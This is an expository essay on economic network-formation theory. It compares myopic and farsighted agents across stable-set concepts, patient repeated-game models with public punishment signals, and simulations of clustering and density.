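Suppose that any two of three firms can set up a joint project. With a single project, each of the two firms in it gets −1. Two projects connect all three firms and earn each of them 1. With all three projects, each firm earns 2. The eight possible networks have only four shapes.

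| Network | Payoffs | Changes that myopic firms make | Where farsighted improving paths lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 each | None | Any network with two links, the complete network |
| One link | −1 for the linked firms, 0 for the third | Cut the link or add a second | The empty network, any network with two links, the complete network |
| Two links | 1 each | Add the third link | The complete network |
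| Three links | 2 each | None | Nowhere |

The empty network and the complete network are both pairwise stable, so the myopic test allows a density of either 0 or 1. Foresighted firms can get from the empty network to the complete one because each compares its current payoff with the 2 it would get in the complete network. Firms 1 and 2, which each get 0, form the first link. Firm 2, which now gets −1, and firm 3, which gets 0, form the second. Firms 1 and 3, which now each get 1, form the last. No path leads back, since every other network gives every firm less than 2. Grandjean, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2010), in *A Characterization of Farsightedly Stable Networks*, give an example with the same pattern, in which only the complete network is stable under foresight.

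### Optimism, caution and three kinds of stable set

Several sequences of link changes may start from the same network, so an agent who changes a link often cannot tell which network the changes will end in. The main solution concepts differ in how she handles this uncertainty.

A set of networks is von Neumann–Morgenstern farsightedly stable if no farsighted improving path leads from one network in the set to another, and every network outside the set has such a path to some network inside it. Grandjean (2010), in *Essays on Social and Economic Networks*, describes the agents in this concept as optimistic, because they act on the best outcome that might follow. In the three-firm example, the only such set contains just the complete network. Other games have no such set. For example, if the only paths lead from network X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z to X, a set of one network fails because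 only one of the other two networks has a path to it, and a larger set fails because a path connects two of its members.

*Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (Chwe, 1993) introduced the largest consistent set, which assumes that agents are cautious and move only if they would gain from every outcome they consider credible. A set of networks is consistent if every possible move away from one of its networks could lead to a network in the set where at least one of those who moved is no better off than before. The largest consistent set contains all the others.

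In the three-firm example, the empty network stays in the set because the firms are cautious. If firms 1 and 2 form a link, the other projects may follow, but one of the firms may also cut the link and leave both with zero again, and that possibility is enough to deter them. Chwe's definition also lets larger groups move together. If all three firms can set up their projects at once, they go straight to the complete network, which no firm wants to change, and the empty network drops out of the set.

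Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch proposed a third concept in *Farsightedly stable networks* (2009). A set of networks is pairwise farsightedly stable if it meets three conditions:

- Deterrence: after any one-link change that leads out of the set, a farsighted improving path can lead back to a network in the set where an agent whose consent the change needed is no better off.
- External stability: from every network outside the set, a farsighted improving path leads to some network in it.
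- Minimality: no smaller set contained in it meets the first two conditions.

These agents are cautious too, but the minimality condition rules out sets that contain unnecessary networks. The complete network meets the first two conditions on its own, so a set that also includes the empty network is not minimal. At least one pairwise farsightedly stable set always exists, and there may be several.

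Foresight can also add sparse networks to the prediction. In Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model with three researchers, the complete network is the only pairwise stable one and gives each researcher a payoff of 2.5. A myopic researcher with one co-author would take on the third researcher, which raises her payoff from 3 to 4. A foresighted one refuses because she expects her two co-authors to start working together, which would leave her with 2.5. Grandjean and colleagues found that the three networks with a single pair, together with the complete network, form a pairwise farsightedly stable set. Other such sets contain the complete network and two networks with two links each.

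### The rules for forming and cutting links

*Networks and Farsighted Stability* (Page, Wooders and Kamat, 2001) applied Chwe's concept to networks with one-way links. It used a "supernetwork", in which each node is a network and arrows mark the moves groups can make and the moves they would like to make. It showed that at least one network is always stable in Chwe's sense. *Stable and Efficient Networks with Farsighted Players* (Bhattacharya, 2009) applied the same concept to the two-way links of Jackson and Wolinsky's framework.

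In one example in their paper, Page and colleagues consider three people who can observe each other's private information. They compare networks with six, five and four of the six possible one-way links.

| One-way links | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

If both people must agree to a link but either can end it, only the network with four links is in the largest consistent set. Starting from six links, person 2 ends one to get a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Person 3 then ends another to get 2.5 instead of 2. Person 2 finishes with 2.1, still more than the 2 she started with. If both people must also agree to end a link, all three networks are stable. If each person decides alone whom to observe, the networks with six and four links are stable. The payoffs and the degree of foresight are the same in all three cases,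 so the linking rule alone can change the predicted density.

In a larger example, each person decides alone whom to observe, gaining 2 or 3 from observing someone and losing 3 or 6 from being observed. Observing one more person always raises the observer's payoff, so the only Nash equilibrium is full observation, where everyone observes everyone else and gets −6. If each observed just one other person, in a ring, they would get −3 each. Foresight rules out full observation, the densest network, because it is not in the largest consistent set, which here contains exactly the networks where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

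### The connections model, by link cost

Vannetelbosch and colleagues worked out pairwise farsightedly stable sets for the connections model, and Grandjean's thesis refined their result for high link costs. The table applies these results to four identical agents with δ = 0.5. Entries for sets with links that cost more than 0.5 come from checking the conditions directly. The three middle rows may have other farsightedly stable sets.

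| Link cost | Pairwise stable networks | Pairwise farsightedly stable sets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Complete (6 links) | The complete network |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | Star (3 links), circle (4 links) | Any single star; all the circles together |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | Star, chain (3 links) | Any single star; two chains with the same agents in the middle |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | Empty | Two chains with the same agents in the middle |
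| Above 0.625 | Empty | The empty network |

Foresight adds links in only one of these ranges, from 0.5 to 0.625. At a cost of 0.55, the agents at the ends of the chain A–B–C–D get 0.325 each and those in the middle get 0.15 each. Starting with no links, A and B can link, then C and D, and finally B and C. Each agent expects to get more in the finished chain than she has just before she forms a link. The order matters because C would refuse to link with D if B and C linked first and A then joined B. C would already have 0.2 at the end of a three-agent chain, and the finished chain would give her only 0.15.

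The chain is not pairwise stable at this cost because B could raise her payoff from 0.15 to 0.2 by cutting her link to A. But C would then have a payoff of −0.1 and could respond by cutting her link to B. A and B could then link again, followed by B and C, which would return B's payoff to 0.15. A cautious B keeps her link to A because cutting it might gain her nothing.

Foresight raises the predicted density from 0 to 0.5 in this range. Clustering stays at zero because a chain has no triangles. The complete network is the only one in the table with triangles, and myopic agents form it too.

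Some of these results hold for any number of agents. When the link cost is below δ − δ², the complete network is the only prediction under either kind of reasoning. When the cost is between δ − δ² and δ, any single star is farsightedly stable. An outer agent in a star gets the highest payoff possible in any network, so agents who expect to become outer agents will cut their other links and then link to the hub.

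By contrast, Watts found that myopic agents who meet at random become less likely to form a star as the population grows. Vannetelbosch and colleagues therefore suggest that foresight makes a star more likely. This is plausible, but a stable set does not show how often each network forms, and other sets can be stable at the same costs. If they are right, foresight would tend to make networks in this cost range sparser, since a star has the fewest links needed to connect everyone.

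When a link costs more than δ, Grandjean's result depends on a cutoff, the highest link cost at which some network with links leaves nobody with a negative payoff. For five agents and δ = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.75, where each agent's payoff in a circle reaches zero. Above the cutoff, the empty network is the only farsightedly stable prediction, even at costs where a star would have a positive total payoff. Any other pairwise stable networks are ruled out because each contains an agent with a negative payoff. She might lose by cutting any one link, but she starts cutting because she expects to end with a payoff of zero.

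At costs between δ and the cutoff, the empty network by itself is not farsightedly stable. For the five agents, this range includes costs from 0.5625 to 0.75, at which myopic agents form no links.

### Villagers, buyers and sellers

Grandjean found a clearer increase in connections in Yann Bramoullé and Rachel Kranton's model of villagers who insure each other against bad harvests. The efficient networks connect everyone, at least indirectly, but myopic villagers form separate groups. At intermediate link costs, some farsightedly stable sets contain only efficient networks. Villagers in small groups accept partnerships that don't benefit them at first because they expect a larger group to attract more members. Those in large groups keep costly links because cutting one might lead others to rearrange theirs. Connecting separate groups adds links but doesn't necessarily create triangles.

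Results for markets are more mixed. In a model by Margarida Corominas-Bosch, each seller has one item, each buyer wants one, and they can trade only if they have a link. When there are as many buyers as sellers and a link costs each trader less than half an item's value, both myopic and foresighted traders form separate pairs, which is efficient. If a link costs either side more than half an item's value, neither kind of trader forms any links.

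In a model by Kranton and Deborah Minehart, sellers auction their items to the buyers linked to them. With one seller, foresight again makes no difference to the number of links. If a link costs each side 0.01 and buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, nine links form, although six would be efficient. Buyers keep joining as long as they expect to gain, even though each new bidder lowers the others' expected gains.

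With two sellers and four buyers, foresighted and myopic reasoning can lead to different results. Grandjean considers link costs of 5/60 for a seller and 1/60 for a buyer. The table gives payoffs in sixtieths.

| Network | Links | Sellers | Buyers | Pairwise stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 each | Yes |
| One seller linked to all four buyers | 4 | 16 and 0 | 2 each | Yes |
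| Each seller linked to two different buyers | 4 | 10 each | 9 each | No |
| Each seller linked to three buyers, two of them shared | 6 | 9 each | 8, 8, 7 and 7 | Yes |

The third network is efficient, but a myopic seller and one of the other seller's buyers would link, because the seller's payoff would rise from 10 to 13 and the buyer's from 9 to 10. The other seller and one of the first seller's buyers would then do the same, and all six traders would end up with less than at the start. The six networks in which each seller has two buyers of her own form a farsightedly stable set. Foresight therefore predicts four links. One of the myopic predictions has fewer links, another has more, and the third has the same number. Clustering cannot change in either market, because links form only between buyers and sellers.

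### When one network is best for everyone

Herings and colleagues proved that if every agent strictly prefers one network to all others, the set containing only that network is the unique pairwise farsightedly stable set. From any other network, agents can reach it by cutting the extra links and adding the missing ones, and everyone who makes a change prefers the final network. No agent can then gain by starting a path to another network. The preferred network is also pairwise stable, but worse networks may also pass the myopic test, as in the three-firm example.

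Few networks are best for everyone when some positions are better than others. In the five-agent star with a link cost of 0.55, for example, the hub is worse off than it would be with no links. But if each connected group splits its total payoff equally, everyone in the star gets 0.52. Myopic agents may still refuse the first link, but foresighted agents end up in a star, which raises density from 0 to 0.4 and leaves clustering at 0.

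Vannetelbosch and colleagues give a condition under which foresight leads to the efficient networks, whether those are dense or sparse. They assume that groups do not affect one another, that payoffs depend only on a network's shape, and that each group shares equally. The efficient networks then form the unique pairwise farsightedly stable set if and only if no smaller group can produce more per person than the whole population can. The connections model meets this condition at every link cost. So does the co-author model with an even number of researchers, where the efficient network consists of separate pairs.

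Under equal sharing, foresight also substitutes for coordination. Grandjean and colleagues showed that if agents move only when every mover strictly gains, foresighted agents who change one link at a time end up in the same networks as myopic agents who can change many links together. The three firms could reach the complete network either way.

### Objections and replies

Agents on a farsighted improving path ignore the payoffs they receive along the way. B would accept her losses in building the five-agent circle even if each step took ten years. This omission matters little if links form quickly and the final network lasts, but it is serious if agents are impatient or changes are slow. Grandjean contrasts the approach with one by Bhaskar Dutta, Sayantan Ghosal and Debraj Ray, in which agents count every period's payoff and discount later ones.

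The definition of a path also requires too little of the agents who move later. Each must prefer the end point to the current network, but she might do better by making a different move. On the way to the chain A–B–C–D, C accepts a place in the middle because 0.15 is better than nothing. She would prefer a place at the end, worth 0.325, but the definition doesn't check whether she could get one. In the approach of Dutta, Ghosal and Ray, agents have correct beliefs about what will follow from each network and choose their moves accordingly, so they don't need to be optimistic or cautious.

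Some concepts allow too many networks. The largest consistent set keeps the empty network in the three-firm example, and all three information-sharing networks when both people must agree to end a link. It is therefore more useful for ruling networks out than for picking one. Each pairwise farsightedly stable set is smaller because it must be minimal, but there may be many such sets. In another three-agent example by Grandjean and colleagues, the complete network and each of the three networks with two links are all farsightedly stable on their own. In one of the paths behind this result, the agents cut every link in the complete network and then rebuild two of them, which is a lot to expect of people whose network already works.

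The number of sets of networks also grows too fast for a computer to search. Three agents can form 8 networks, which can be combined into 255 non-empty sets. Four agents can form 64 networks, which can be combined into about 1.8 × 10^19. Grandjean's program for finding the pairwise farsightedly stable sets could handle only three agents.

Theorems can replace some of the searching. Herings and colleagues showed that a single network is farsightedly stable on its own exactly when a farsighted improving path leads to it from every other network. This is how the result for stars covers populations of any size. Grandjean says that he and his co-authors chose the concept because it is easier to work with, not because they think it describes foresighted people better than other concepts do. Even so, for link costs between δ and the cutoff, his general result establishes only that the empty network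 is not stable on its own. It does not identify which networks replace the empty one, so we cannot use it to tell how much denser or more clustered they would be in a large population.

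## Foresight as patience in a game that continues

On a farsighted improving path, agents judge each step only by the final network. If they instead receive a payoff in every period, losses along the way also count, more so the longer they last, and how far ahead agents look depends on their patience. An agent with discount factor γ values a payoff t periods away at γᵗ times the same payoff now. A payoff of 1 in every period, starting now, is therefore worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 10 if γ = 0.9 and 100 if γ = 0.99.

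In the five-agent circle with a link cost of 0.55, B's payoffs were −0.05, −0.10, 0.15 and 0.275 while the circle was being built, and 0.4 from then on. If one link forms in each period, this stream is worth more than staying at zero once γ exceeds about 0.47. If agents meet at random, each link can form only when one particular pair out of ten meets. B then spends about ten periods at each stage, including the two with negative payoffs, and needs a γ of about 0.90.

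### Agents who react only to the current network

Dutta, Ghosal and Ray (2005), in *Farsighted network formation*, model a game that never ends. In each period, a random pair of agents meets. The two can form a link if both agree, and either can cut any of her existing links. All agents then receive their payoffs in the resulting network. Agents' actions can depend on the current network and on which pair has met, but not on how the network came about.

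The value of a network g to agent k at the start of a period is

V_k(g) = expected value of [u_k(g′) + γ × V_k(g′)]

where g′ is the network that this period's meeting produces. The expectation covers who meets and any randomness in what they choose. A plan of action for all agents is an equilibrium if no two agents who meet would both gain by changing their decision about their own link, and neither would gain by changing which links she cuts. This must hold in every network, including those that the agents never reach. Agents with γ = 0 are myopic, and agents with γ near 1 are foresighted.

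Dutta and his co-authors proved that an equilibrium always exists if agents can randomise, but in equilibrium the agents may keep changing their links forever.

Patience doesn't guarantee efficiency. In their main example, three agents receive these payoffs in each period:

| Network | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 each | 0 |
| One link | 1 for each linked agent, 0 for the third | 2 |
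| Two links | 0 each | 0 |
| Three links | 1 each | 3 |

The complete network is efficient. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have a link, γ = 0.9, and everyone plans to form every missing link. If agent 1 meets agent 3 and links to him, all three get nothing until agents 2 and 3 meet, which takes three periods on average. Agent 1 then gets 1 per period again. Linking is worth 7.5 to her. Refusing and leaving it to agent 2 to link with agent 3 is worth 8.1, because she keeps her payoff of 1 in the meantime. Agent 2 would also rather wait. The advantage of waiting is 9(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ)², which shrinks as γ approaches 1 but never reaches zero.

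Dutta and colleagues also checked plans in which an agent drops her partner for the third agent. When γ is close enough to 1, someone always gains by departing from such a plan. So no pure-strategy equilibrium leads to the complete network from every starting point. Agents who start with no links form one and stop there, although in some equilibria they would keep the complete network if they already had it.

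Myopic agents would do the same, so patience adds no links here. If the agents instead reasoned along farsighted improving paths, only the complete network would be stable. Agent 1 would be indifferent between her current payoff and the final one, agent 3 would gain, and neither would take into account the periods with zero payoff. For the same payoffs, the predicted density is therefore 1 with farsighted improving paths and 0.33 with patient agents.

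However, the negative result depends on a tie in payoffs. If each agent's payoff in the complete network were 1.1 instead of 1, waiting would delay a gain, and sufficiently patient agents could all agree to link at every meeting.

### When patient agents reach the complete network

Dutta and colleagues give two conditions under which some equilibrium leads to the complete network from any start. One is that a new link always raises the current payoffs of the two agents it connects. In that equilibrium, agents form every link they can, however patient they are. Myopic agents also reach the complete network, which may be inefficient. In one example with three agents, a single link gives each of the two linked agents a payoff of 1. Two links give the middle agent 1.25 and the others 0.25 each, and three links give every agent 0.5. Each new link benefits the two agents who form it, but the total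 payoff falls from 2 with one link to 1.5 with three. With foresight, there is also an equilibrium in which the network stays at a single link.

The other condition is increasing returns. Small networks have negative total payoffs, but beyond some threshold each further link raises both the group's total and the payoffs of the two agents who form it. The complete network is then efficient, but the agents who start building it bear the early losses. In an example by Dutta and colleagues, three agents split the total payoff equally within each connected group. With one link, the two linked agents each get −2 per period. With two links, all three agents get −1 each, and in the complete network they get 1 each.

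Myopic agents who start with no links never form any. Patient agents want the complete network, but each would rather join late. If the other two always agree to link and γ = 0.9, an agent can expect a discounted total of 1.4 if she accepts the first link and 3.2 if she refuses until the others have linked. Everyone accepting every link therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

Nevertheless, Dutta and colleagues proved that with equal sharing and enough patience, some equilibrium leads to the complete network. Once a group has passed the threshold, its members gain from every further link. Patient agents who are one link short of the threshold will form that link, so it is worthwhile to form the one before it, and so on back to the empty network. Some agents may refuse to link for a while, but not forever. In the three-agent example, density and clustering both rise from 0 to 1.

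The same condition also allows a much worse equilibrium. In another of their examples, four agents get 1 each in the complete network, every other network with links has a negative total payoff, and a network with only one link gives −50 to each of the two linked agents. Suppose everyone expects each pair that meets to cut all its links. An agent who keeps her links gets 1 now, but half of the six possible pairs exclude her, and if one of those pairs meets next, she will be left with a single link and a payoff of −50. She therefore cuts her links first. This holds for any γ above 6/151 (about 0.04), so very little foresight is enough to destroy the network. Myopic agents would keep it, because cutting a link lowers their payoffs immediately.

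### A public signal and the threat of isolation

Agents who know only the current network cannot treat someone differently because of what happened earlier. Song and van der Schaar give them a little memory. The random meetings and the consent rule stay the same, but every agent can cut her links in any period, whether or not she has just met someone.

All agents also see a public signal with two values, cooperation and punishment. The signal depends on a target network g and a number of periods K. It starts at cooperation and stays there as long as agents form and keep the links in g whenever they can, and form no others. If a pair deviates, the signal switches to punishment for K periods and then back to cooperation. Agents don't learn who deviated, and the signal doesn't show how much of the punishment is left.

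All agents follow the same strategy. During cooperation, each agent forms and keeps exactly her links in g. During punishment, she cuts all her links and refuses new ones, so everyone's payoff is zero. When the punishment ends, the agents rebuild the network from nothing.

Song and van der Schaar's Theorem 1 covers every network g in which each agent's payoff is positive. For each one, there is a punishment length K and a minimum level of patience above which this strategy is an equilibrium that leads to g. The agents reach g from any starting network and after any history, and then keep it. The signal must reveal at least its two values, but it may reveal more.

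The proof compares the gain from one deviation with what the deviator loses during the punishment:

1. Nobody can gain by deviating during the punishment. A new link needs two willing agents, and everyone else refuses.
2. During cooperation, it is enough to check a single deviation after which the agent returns to the strategy. Her immediate gain is at most some fixed amount v, because there are only finitely many networks.
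3. After the punishment, she may restart from a more favourable network than she would otherwise have had. This advantage is never worth more than some amount A, however patient she is, because the agents reach g quickly on average. With N agents, the chance that some pair still hasn't met after t periods is at most M(1 − 1/M)^t, where M = N(N − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. This bound falls towards zero.
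4. If she doesn't deviate, she can expect at least some amount m over the next K periods. Since g pays her a positive amount per period, m becomes as large as needed when K is long and γ is near 1.

Her total gain from deviating is therefore less than

v + γ^(K+1) × A − γ × m

which is negative when K is long enough and γ is close enough to 1.

This threat makes Q keep her link to R in the earlier four-agent example. She would gain 1 by dropping the link, but with γ = 0.9, she would lose 18.9 from even a single period of punishment, not counting the time it takes to rebuild the network.

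The theorem's requirement that payoffs be positive is also almost a necessary condition. An agent who got less than zero in a lasting network would cut all her links. The theorem doesn't cover the case in which someone gets exactly zero. In the five-agent star with a link cost of 0.55, the hub gets −0.2, so no threat can keep her there, no matter how patient she is or how much the others gain.

### How the signal reverses the negative result

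The three agents who stopped at one link in Dutta and colleagues' example can reach the complete network if they have this signal. The payoffs there are positive for everyone, so Theorem 1 applies. Song and van der Schaar report that the strategy is an equilibrium if γ is above 0.97 and K is at least 60.

They restate the example with a payoff of 2 for each of the two linked agents, apparently because they mistook the pair's total for an individual payoff. With those numbers, a single link would produce a total of 4 and the complete network would not be efficient. The reversal also holds with the original payoffs, and it requires much less patience than their figures suggest. At γ = 0.9, agent 1 still values linking to agent 3 at 7.5. Refusing was worth 8.1 when she could leave the task to agent 2, but a punishment of only two periods lowers that to about 6.4, so she accepts.

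The payoffs and the agents' patience are the same in both cases, but the cases differ in whether agents can react to a refusal. When agent 1 refuses agent 3, the network stays as it was before they met, so agents who see only the network cannot react to the refusal. The prediction therefore depends on what agents are assumed to remember, as well as on their foresight and patience.

The later paper *Tractability and Phase Transitions in Endogenous Network Formation* (2023) uses forward-looking agents whose strategies depend only on the current network, which excludes this kind of threat. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic network formation with farsighted players and limited capacities*, replace the endless game with a fixed number of stages. In one of their two versions, each agent has a single budget of time or effort for the whole game, so she can't use later what she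 puts into a link now.

### What collective punishment demands

Because the signal doesn't identify the deviator, all agents lose their links, even those who didn't deviate. An agent carries out the punishment only because she expects everyone else to do so, in which case she has nobody to link to. The population would be better off if it agreed to forgive and rebuild at once, but if agents expected that, the threat would no longer deter them from deviating.

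Song and van der Schaar partly address this problem by considering smaller groups that might form a network of their own. They assume that agents know how many periods of punishment remain, and that no group could leave the target network and make some of its members better off without making other members worse off. Sufficiently patient groups then prefer to wait out the punishment if the remaining time is short enough, and more patient groups will wait longer. This result doesn't cover an agreement among all agents to end the punishment early.

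*Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) studies favour exchange under stricter rules, in which punishment must be local and agents must have no reason to renegotiate it. Any two people who exchange favours must then have a friend in common, so every link belongs to a triangle. Song and van der Schaar's collective punishment does not restrict the network's shape in this way.

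The signal also needs a source, and Song and van der Schaar suggest that newspapers, television or websites could provide it. But in many communities people learn about misconduct from its victims, and Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, show that victims may prefer to misbehave themselves rather than report what happened. If the community shuns offenders permanently, this temptation is so strong that cooperation can be no greater than two partners could enforce by themselves. Temporary punishment can support more cooperation.

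Mistakes are a further problem. Song and van der Schaar proved that if each agent acts at random with a small enough probability, the agents will still be in the target network almost all the time. How small the probability must be depends on population size. If each of 1,000 agents made a mistake once in 10,000 periods on average, someone would make one about every ten periods of cooperation, and 60 periods without links could follow each time. Rebuilding would also be slow, because with one meeting per period and 499,500 possible pairs, a given pair would wait about half a million periods to meet.

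So far, everyone has known how valuable the others are. In Theorem 3, agents know only their own type at first and learn another agent's type by linking to her. The strategy now has three stages:

- Agents form every link they can until all types are known. The others permanently exclude anyone who refuses.
- They then keep a temporary network for a fixed number of periods. It rewards those who will have no links in the final network, since they would otherwise have no reason to reveal their types.
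- Finally, they build the target network and protect it with the same temporary punishments as before.

This works if agents are patient enough and suitable temporary and final networks exist for every combination of types. The guarantee is weaker than in Theorem 1 because agents reach the target if they follow the plan from the start, but not necessarily after every history. Unexpected events can leave them with different beliefs about one another, which makes it hard to agree on a network again.

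Not knowing each other's types can even help impatient agents. An agent refuses a link that she knows will bring her less than it costs, but she may accept the same link if she knows only that the average agent is worth the cost. Song and van der Schaar found the opposite for very patient agents. If such agents can sustain a network when types are private information, they can also sustain it when types are known, but the reverse need not hold.

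### Sparse networks as well as dense ones

Theorem 1 resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than she could guarantee herself. An agent can guarantee herself a payoff of zero by having no links, so any network that gives every agent a positive payoff can last if everyone expects it to. In the published 2020 version, Song and van der Schaar call the result a "tight characterization" of the networks that agents can sustain.

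The range of such networks is wide. Consider four identical agents again, with a direct link worth 10, a decay factor of 0.5 and a link cost of 6. Each link gives both of its agents a net benefit of at least 4, so every network in which nobody is isolated meets the condition. That includes seven of the 11 possible shapes, whereas only the star and the circle are pairwise stable. Patient agents can sustain networks as different as two separate pairs, with a density of 0.33, no clustering and a payoff of 4 for each agent, and the complete network, with a density and clustering of 1 and a payoff of 12 each. They can sustain the pairs even though everyone would be better off in any of the other six shapes, because an agent who linked across the pairs would trigger the punishment. As before, the empty network is also an equilibrium.

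A higher decay factor makes distant agents more valuable, and it can expand but never shrink the set of networks that patient agents can sustain. But it can also change which network is efficient, and the agents may be unable to sustain the new one. In one of Song and van der Schaar's examples, one agent is worth 3 to anyone who links to her, three others are worth 0.5 each, and a link costs 2. With a decay factor of 0.1, the efficient network is empty, and the agents can sustain it. With a factor of 0.8, the efficient network is a star around the valuable agent. Each outer agent would get 1.8, but the hub would get −4.5 and would cut her links.

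In Song and van der Schaar's simulated population of 1,000, every agent is worth at least 6 and a link costs 5, so Theorem 1 again covers every network without isolated agents. These networks range from 500 separate pairs, with a density of 0.001 and no triangles, to the complete network. Song and van der Schaar predict that foresighted agents will form the efficient network, but under Theorem 1 the 500 pairs are also an equilibrium outcome.

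## The comparison behind the claim of denser and more clustered networks

Patient agents with a public signal can sustain almost any network in which everyone gains, so foresight alone does not determine whether the network is dense or sparse. To get a definite prediction, Song and van der Schaar select the efficient network. They derive its shape for agents who differ in value, measure its clustering in a population of 1,000, and compare the result with networks formed by simulated myopic agents and with data from real networks.

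### The efficient network when agents differ in value

Their Theorem 2 covers the connections model with two types of agent, worth f_H and f_L (f_H > f_L) to anyone who links to them. As in the case of Q and R, a link between two agents who are already two steps apart is worth its total cost if (1 − δ) times their average value exceeds c. The efficient network contains every link that meets this condition.

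A link that fails the test may still be worth having if it connects someone who would otherwise be isolated. One link to a high-value hub is the cheapest way to do that, because it puts the newcomer within two steps of everyone the hub knows. With n_H high-value and n_L low-value agents, attaching the low-value agents to a connected group of high-value ones in this way raises the total if

f_H + f_L + δ[(n_H − 1)(f_H + f_L) + (n_L − 1)f_L] > 2c

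The left side is what each low-value agent contributes: her link to the hub, her indirect connections to the other high-value agents, and half the value of her indirect connections to other low-value agents. This contribution grows with the number of low-value agents, so the efficient network includes either all of them or none.

The next table applies the theorem to three agents worth 16 and three worth 10, with δ = 0.6. There are 15 possible links.

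| Link cost c | Efficient network | Links | Density | Average local clustering | Pairwise stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Complete | 15 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 to 5.2 | All links except those between two agents worth 10 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.85 | No |
| 5.2 to 6.4 | Triangle of the agents worth 16, one of whom is also linked to everyone else | 6 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 6.4 to 29.1 | Star with a hub worth 16 | 5 | 0.33 | 0 | Only up to a cost of 10 |
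| Above 29.1 | Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

At link costs below 10, myopic agents would break up the efficient network only in the second row, because each agent worth 16 loses a little on every link to an agent worth 10. This is the same one-sided loss that led Q to refuse R. In the other rows below 10, myopic agents would keep the efficient network, although agents may need foresight to reach it. Between 10 and 12.4, patient agents can hold together a star that a myopic hub would abandon. Above 12.4, the hub's payoff is negative, so no threat can make her stay. Since a star has no triangles, foresight in this example can protect an efficient network with clustering only when the link cost is between 4 and 5.2.

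With more than two types, Song and van der Schaar find that the efficient network has up to four groups of agents, in descending order of value:

- a core, whose members are all linked to one another
- a first periphery, whose members link to every core agent of at least one type but not to each other
- a second periphery, whose members each have a single link, all to the same core agent
- isolated agents, who are not worth the cost of a link

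They add that in large populations such networks have a small diameter and many links and triangles per agent. But both numbers depend on how many agents belong to the core and the first periphery. If the core is a single agent and everyone else is linked only to her, the network is a star, with just under one link per agent.

### What the simulations found

Their 2015 preprint makes the comparison with real networks in a table. Two of the columns come from simulations of 1,000 myopic agents who meet at random and judge links by pairwise stability. In the first simulation, every agent is worth 10. In the second, a sixth of the agents are worth 16, a third are worth 10 and half are worth 6. The link cost is 5 and δ is 0.6 in both. The foresighted column describes the efficient network for the second population and does not come from a simulation.

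| Network | Agents | Average local clustering | Closed-triangle fraction | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users | 4,039 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 8 |
| Physics co-authors | 12,008 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 13 |
| Myopic, identical agents | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Myopic, three types | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Foresighted, three types | 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 2 |

On both measures of clustering, the foresighted network is closer to the real networks than either myopic network is. In the preprint, Song and van der Schaar call the real networks "considerably closer" to the foresighted model. In the abstract of the 2020 published version, they claim only "a modest improvement in prediction" over models with myopic agents.

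The diameter is 2 in all three models, so it is not evidence that the foresighted network is denser than the myopic ones. Song and van der Schaar attribute the larger diameters of the real networks to how people meet. In the models every pair is equally likely to meet, but in real life some pairs meet often and others hardly ever.

The table has no foresighted column for identical agents. At these values, the method used for three types would have given the opposite result for them, with the foresighted network sparser and less clustered than the myopic one. When everyone is worth 10, a direct link between two agents who are two steps apart gives each of them 4 and costs each of them 5. The efficient network is therefore a star, with 999 links and no clustering. The myopic simulation for the same agents gave an average local clustering of 0.14. Since that network also connects everyone and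 contains triangles, it must have at least 1,000 links.

Some of the rise in clustering is also unrelated to foresight. With myopic agents, moving from identical agents to three types raised average local clustering from 0.14 to 0.20.

A smaller mismatch between the columns comes from the length of the simulations, which ran until each pair had met at least twice on average. If they stopped at exactly two, about 14 per cent of pairs had never met and so couldn't have linked. The efficient network has no links missing for this reason. If foresighted agents started with no links and built the efficient network for the same length of time, average local clustering would be about 0.37 rather than 0.43. That is still well above 0.20, so the length of the runs can't account for most of the difference.

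### Rebuilding the foresighted network

The preprint gives no link counts for any of the models, but the efficient network can be worked out from the stated values. There are about 167 agents worth 16, 333 worth 10 and 500 worth 6. Two agents should link directly if their values add up to more than 2 × 5/0.4 = 25. Two agents worth 16 total 32, and an agent worth 16 and one worth 10 total 26, so both kinds of pair should link. No other pair exceeds 25, so the agents worth 6 each get a single link to a hub.

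The figures below are calculations from these values.

| Agents | Number | Linked to | Links each | Local clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub, worth 16 | 1 | Everyone | 999 | 0.14 |
| Others worth 16 | 166 | Everyone worth 16 or 10 | 499 | 0.56 |
| Worth 10 | 333 | Everyone worth 16 | 167 | 1 |
| Worth 6 | 500 | The hub | 1 | 0 |

The core has 13,861 internal links, 55,611 links to the agents worth 10, and 500 to the agents worth 6, for a total of 69,972. The density is 0.14. Average local clustering is 0.4253, compared with 0.4251 in the preprint.

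The network has 5,378,068 triangles and 9,605,676 open triples, so its closed-triangle fraction is 0.359, close to the preprint's 0.357. The preprint must therefore use this fraction as its measure of "global clustering", because the ratio that counts each triangle three times would be 0.63.

More than three quarters of the average local clustering comes from the 333 agents worth 10. Each knows only members of the core, who all know each other, so her local clustering is 1. Half the population has no clustering.

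### A pairwise stable network for the same agents

The myopic columns show where two random processes ended up, while the foresighted column shows the best network the agents could have. A fairer comparison would also choose the myopic network instead of taking it from a random process. Suppose the 167 agents worth 16 form a clique, and one of them, the hub, is also linked to the other 833 agents, who have no other links. Every agent is then within two steps of every other agent.

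This network is pairwise stable:

- Two agents worth 16 keep their link because each would lose at least 6.4 by cutting it and save only 5.
- The hub keeps her links to the agents worth 10 and 6 because each of them is worth more to her than the 5 she pays.
- Nobody worth 10 or 6 would cut her only link, which connects her to the other 999 agents.
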